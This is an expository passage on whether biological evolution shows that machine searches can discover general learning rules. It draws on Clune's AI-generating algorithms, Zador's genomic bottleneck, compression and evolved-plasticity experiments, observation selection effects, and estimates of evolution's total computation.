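Biological evolution has the same two loops as the machine searches. Natural selection changes brains over many generations, and each brain learns within its own lifetime. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls Darwinian evolution the first algorithm to generate general intelligence, and so the only approach we can be certain works. He proposes AI-generating algorithms, which would search for network designs, learning algorithms and training environments together, so that people wouldn't have to invent dozens of parts and fit them together.

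Clune also argues from the history of computer vision. Researchers first wrote the rules by hand, then combined hand-designed features with learning, and from about 2012 got better results by learning the whole system. He expects learning algorithms to go the same way. Optimizers have not clearly done so, since the hand-designed Muon overtook Lion. Evolution is therefore his stronger evidence, but what it supports depends on what a genome contains.

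### Too little room for a wiring diagram

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) compares the size of the human genome with the size of the brain's wiring diagram. The genome has about 3 billion letters of DNA. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least a thousand connections each. Specifying the target of one connection takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so listing all $10^{14}$ connections takes $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. That is about 600,000 times the genome's total capacity.

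The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of its connections. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck. A short rule can wire a network of any size. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid. The worm *C. elegans* has no such bottleneck, because a table of which of its 302 neurons connect takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million.

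The genome's size sets only an upper limit on the length of the brain's learning rule, so the rule need not be short. Six billion bits are enough for 50 million rules of Lion's length, or for more than 90 copies of VeLO. The limit also depends on the language the rule is written in, as it does for optimizers, because a genome works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it.

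Zador suspects that the bottleneck is useful. The human genome could have been larger, since the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA. A small genome favours wiring rules that work in many parts of the brain. The parts of the cortex that process sight and sound, for example, have quite similar wiring.

### Growing a network from a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much ability survives this kind of compression. They gave every neuron in an ordinary artificial network a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that mark the surface of a real neuron. A much smaller genomic network takes two neurons' labels and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produces all the weights of the large network.

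The researchers trained the two networks in turn. The large network trained briefly on its task, and the genomic network then learned to approximate the resulting weights. This approximation became the large network's starting weights for the next round. For handwritten digits, they repeated this 500 times. The table compares the large network's accuracy before any further training with the accuracy of a normally trained network, and guessing gives 10%.

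| Task | Weights and other parameters | Compression | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

A network that played the video game BeamRider kept almost all its skill after about 3,500-fold compression. This is far less than the 600,000-fold mismatch between the information in the human brain's wiring and the capacity of the genome. But larger networks may compress further, because the smallest genomic network that can label every neuron grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

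The compressed networks started with a large advantage but learned no faster. On CIFAR-10, their learning curves matched those of randomly initialized networks once the latter had reached the same accuracy. Transfer to new tasks was uneven. A genome made for digits slightly slowed learning on clothing images, while one made for CIFAR-10 helped with house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did.

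These experiments show that a small genome can encode a great deal of useful wiring. They provide little evidence about how hard it is to find learning rules, because the large network always learned by gradient descent and the outer loop changed only its starting weights. The outer loop also used gradient descent. Each generation inherited what the previous one had learned, which Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

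### Evolving rules for spiking neurons

In *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks*, Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) searched directly for learning rules in more realistic simulated neurons, which communicate through brief pulses called spikes. A plasticity rule describes how the strength of a synapse, the connection between two neurons, changes with their activity. The researchers used the same formula for every synapse, partly because DNA can't specify each one separately, and included only quantities that a synapse might have access to. They evolved the formulas by genetic programming, starting from random ones. As in the search for Lion, a formula could contain unused parts.

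In one task, a student neuron had to copy the voltage of a teacher neuron that received the same inputs. About half the runs found a good rule, and two of them found exactly this one:

$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,(v - u)\,s_j$$

Here $v$ is the teacher's voltage, $u$ is the student's, and $s_j$ measures the recent spikes from input $j$. This rule had already been published for this kind of neuron. Like the delta rule in Chalmers's experiment, it multiplies an error by an input. Other runs produced formulas that looked different but did nearly the same thing. One had the extra factor $(2u-1)/v$, which is close to 2 because the two voltages are large and nearly equal, so it does little more than double the learning rate.

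In another task, a neuron had to fire in response to some input patterns and stay quiet for others. The reward $R$ was 1 for a correct response and –1 for a wrong one. Each synapse also had an eligibility trace $E_j$, which records how far its recent input coincided with unexpected activity in the neuron. Some runs found a published rule, $\eta(R-1)E_j$, which changes the weights only after mistakes. Others found new rules that scored up to 18% higher. One of the new rules is

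$$\Delta w_j = \eta\,(R - B)\,E_j$$

where $B$ is a running average of the size of the reward, ignoring its sign. Since that size is always 1 in this task, $B$ goes from 0 towards 1 however well the neuron does, and reaches 0.63 after 100 trials. It is effectively a clock. The neuron learns from both successes and mistakes at first, and later almost only from mistakes. Jordan and colleagues point out that this could cause trouble when the task changes, unless something resets the average.

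In the last task, a neuron had to pick out a recurring pattern of spikes among random ones, without feedback. Half the runs succeeded, with a variety of rules. One rule strengthens a synapse whenever the input and output spikes are close together in time, whichever comes first. Another strengthens it only if the input spike comes first, and weakens it sharply if the order is reversed. After every spike, both rules also make small adjustments that help separate strong synapses from weak ones.

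The runs thus found the same underlying rule when the neuron received a precise error signal, but different rules when it could use only correlations. When many rules work, finding one of them is easier than finding a particular one, but a search then can't show which rule real brains use. Jordan and colleagues suggest that some of the variety biologists measure in synapses may likewise reflect different rules with the same function.

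The searches were small, and in every task only one neuron had to learn. Each run needed roughly 1,000 to 10,000 simulations, and a few parallel runs took one or two days on a single machine. The researchers also supplied part of the solution to the reward task. They included an eligibility trace that comes from the mathematics of policy gradients, so the search began with most of a gradient method in place.

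Other brain-like rules come from meta-training by gradient descent. Clune describes networks in which each weight has a fixed part, set by the outer loop, and a part that changes during the network's lifetime when the neurons at both ends are active together. These networks outperformed LSTMs on some memory problems. In a related system, some neurons switch learning on or off in the rest of the network, which let it learn 600 tasks in a row with little forgetting.

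### The argument from evolution

Applied to learning rules, the argument from evolution has four steps:

1. Natural selection produced brains that can learn many different things, without a designer.
2. The instructions for such a brain fit into a genome, so they are short.
3. Since a blind process found them, such instructions can't be extremely rare.
4. Engineers can direct their searches, so they should be able to find instructions that work as well.

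Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of a closely related argument about human-level intelligence as a whole. In the first, engineers replay evolution on computers, so the argument depends on an estimate of the computing power required. In the second, evolution's success only shows that the problem isn't too difficult, and engineers solve it in some other way. The second version requires independent grounds for confidence in the engineers' ability, and if those grounds were strong enough, the argument from evolution would be unnecessary.

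The second step is weaker than it sounds because six billion bits, though few compared with a wiring diagram, are far more than the one or two hundred bits that program searches have found. The remaining steps depend on what evolution produced, how much luck was involved and how much computation it used.

### Did evolution produce a general learner?

Zador argues that most animal behaviour isn't learned. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. If two species end up equally capable, the one that starts out more capable will outcompete the other, because more of its young survive long enough to breed. Selection therefore tends to limit learning to what an animal can't know in advance, such as where the fruit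 trees are.

Much of what looks like clever learning may also depend on innate preparation. Humans have a brain area specialized for faces, and a person learns which faces belong to whom. Evolution also set the drives that guide what an animal learns. Blood attracts sharks and fox urine repels rats without any training. DiscoRL, by contrast, received its reward from the designers of video games.

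A child may need few examples because of the brain it starts with, even if its update rule is no better than gradient descent. If so, a search might well discard the brain's update rule after testing it on a network with random starting weights. The experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues at least show that good starting weights and fast learning are separate achievements.

The objection is more convincing for insects than for people, who spend an unusually long time learning. Zador himself thinks that similar circuits in different parts of the cortex may serve many different tasks, and he sees no evidence that human brains use fundamental principles that mouse brains lack. So evolution did produce fairly general ways of learning, but along with bodies, senses, drives and innate circuits. The success of the combination doesn't show that its learning rule would be useful alone, or that a search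 could find the rule without the rest.

### Could evolution have been lucky?

We can't infer that intelligence is easy to evolve simply from the fact that it evolved on Earth. Even if intelligent life developed on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, the beings there would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet, just as they would if it did so on every planet with life. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

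Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this effect. They differ, for example, over a fair coin toss that creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of whatever group of observers exists. Your existence is then no evidence about the coin, since somebody exists either way. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people like you, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads.

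Applied to planets, the self-indication assumption makes easy evolution as much as $10^{1000}$ times more probable than before, which would outweigh almost any contrary evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about the world from almost no observation. Under the self-sampling assumption, we have to look for evidence that the selection effect can't explain.

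Convergent evolution provides some evidence about how much luck the evolution of intelligence required. Intelligent observers are bound to find that brains evolved among their own ancestors, but they need not find that complex brains evolved in distant relatives as well. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still developed complex memory and tool use, as did crows and elephants, whose lines separated from ours much later. Getting from a simple nervous system to these abilities therefore probably did not require extraordinary luck.

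This evidence has a serious gap when applied to learning rules. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that this ancestor may also have passed on some obscure mechanism that later intelligence depends on. A good rule for changing synapses could be such a mechanism. If the rule is older than the common ancestor, octopuses and crows show that evolution could build on it several times, but not that it was easy to find.

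The timing of evolution is also evidence about how many hard steps it required, where a step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet remains habitable. On planets where all $n$ hard steps happened in time, the chance that they were finished within the first fraction $f$ of the habitable period is about $f^n$. Humans appeared when roughly 80% of Earth's habitable period had passed. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early is $0.8^7$, or 21%. With a hundred, it would be about one in five billion. The same model implies, with high confidence, that at most one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

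So evolution can't have depended on hundreds of very improbable steps, but the model doesn't limit how improbable each of a few such steps was. Suppose a burglar has an hour to open several locks by trial and error, and we hear only about burglars who succeed. In those cases, a lock that normally takes a million years to open will seem to have taken about as long as one that normally takes ten hours. Evolving the first workable learning rule could have been one of these extremely improbable steps.

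### How much did evolution compute?

To estimate what a replay of evolution would take, Shulman and Bostrom assume that about $10^{25}$ neurons were active at any time over a billion years. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. Fitting the billion years into one year of computing would then require

$$10^{25} \times 10^3 \times 10^9 = 10^{37}$$

operations per second. Other neuron models give them a range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$, although the least demanding assumptions they list come to about $10^{34}$. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. They conclude that even another century of progress at the historical rate would not close the gap.

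Ajeya Cotra made a lower estimate in a 2020 draft report. The report forecasts advanced AI by treating computing power as the main constraint, according to a visual summary by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm. This gives about $10^{41}$ operations in total. Shulman and Bostrom's rate of $10^{37}$ operations per second would produce about 3,000 times as many in a year.

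Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, notes that the estimate has a weight of only 10% in Cotra's final forecast. He still considers it important because he accepts that a search with as much computation as evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as humans. But he objects that the estimate counts only the computation done in brains, while rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. Shulman and Bostrom respond to this kind of objection by arguing that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning may work better than a faithful copy of nature and would take much less computation.

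Even if each core did 100 billion operations per second, the 1.2 million core-hours of an AutoML-Zero experiment would come to only about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations. Cotra's figure is more than $10^{20}$ times larger.

Evolution, however, was not a search for a learning rule. Much of its selection acted on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept arising. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to avoid much of this waste, but they have no basis for saying whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 5 orders of magnitude would bring Cotra's total to $10^{36}$ operations, which is far beyond any computer. A reduction of 25 would bring it to $10^{16}$, which one of those cores could do in little more than a day. This range is too wide for the estimate to settle whether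 a directed search is feasible.

### What the machine searches add

The machine searches could support the third step of the argument by showing that good learning rules aren't rare. How much support they give depends on how they differ from evolution.

Natural selection favors learning only where it leads to more offspring. The machine searches score learning directly, which makes their task easier, so their successes are weaker evidence about what an undirected process can find. Direct scoring also can't guide a search when every early candidate gets the same score. Clune repeats an example from Stanley and Lehman that nobody could breed intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on an IQ test, because they would all score zero. AutoML-Zero could start from empty programs because even a crude program does slightly better than an empty one on its tasks.

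The difference in the number of trials has the opposite effect. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had been an independent random trial, that would have been enough to find a program of 100 to 133 bits by blind search, which is about the length of Lion in the language used to search for it. Most creatures were near-copies of their parents and most had no neurons, so the real figure is lower. A machine search that finds a rule in a trillion trials or fewer is therefore stronger evidence than evolution's success that such rules are common, to the extent that people didn't build the answer into the search. But a test that takes less than a millisecond can't show whether a rule would support a lifetime of learning.

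A genome affects behaviour only indirectly, by growing a body and a brain. Evolution had to find the machinery for growth, a rule for changing synapses and a way of applying that rule throughout the brain. The programs in machine searches run on a finished computer, and designers usually decide in advance that every weight follows the same rule, so these searches are weaker evidence about biological evolution. People have also had limited success imitating evolution's indirect route. *Complex computation from developmental priors* observes that artificial evolution of networks has not yet matched nature in systematically discovering powerful designs.

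Evolution started without gradients, so searches that were given them, such as the one that found Lion, are weak evidence about how hard it is to discover learning from scratch. AutoML-Zero and the student neuron of Jordan and colleagues are better evidence, because those searches had to build the update from simpler quantities. The fourth step of the argument looks stronger for engineers because they already have gradients and don't need to repeat that part of evolution's work.

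The environment may be the most important difference. Animals had to cope with changing climates, new food and other animals that were also evolving, while most machine searches used a handful of small tasks. Both Chalmers's experiment and DiscoRL's poor result with grid worlds suggest that general rules emerge only from varied tasks. Success or failure in a narrow environment is therefore weak evidence of whether a search can find a general learner, because a general rule has little chance to outperform a specialized one there. Letting programs compete adds some variety, but as Clune points out, no amount of practice at Go will teach a program to drive. He would have the search generate the environments too, which he considers the hardest and least studied part of his proposal.
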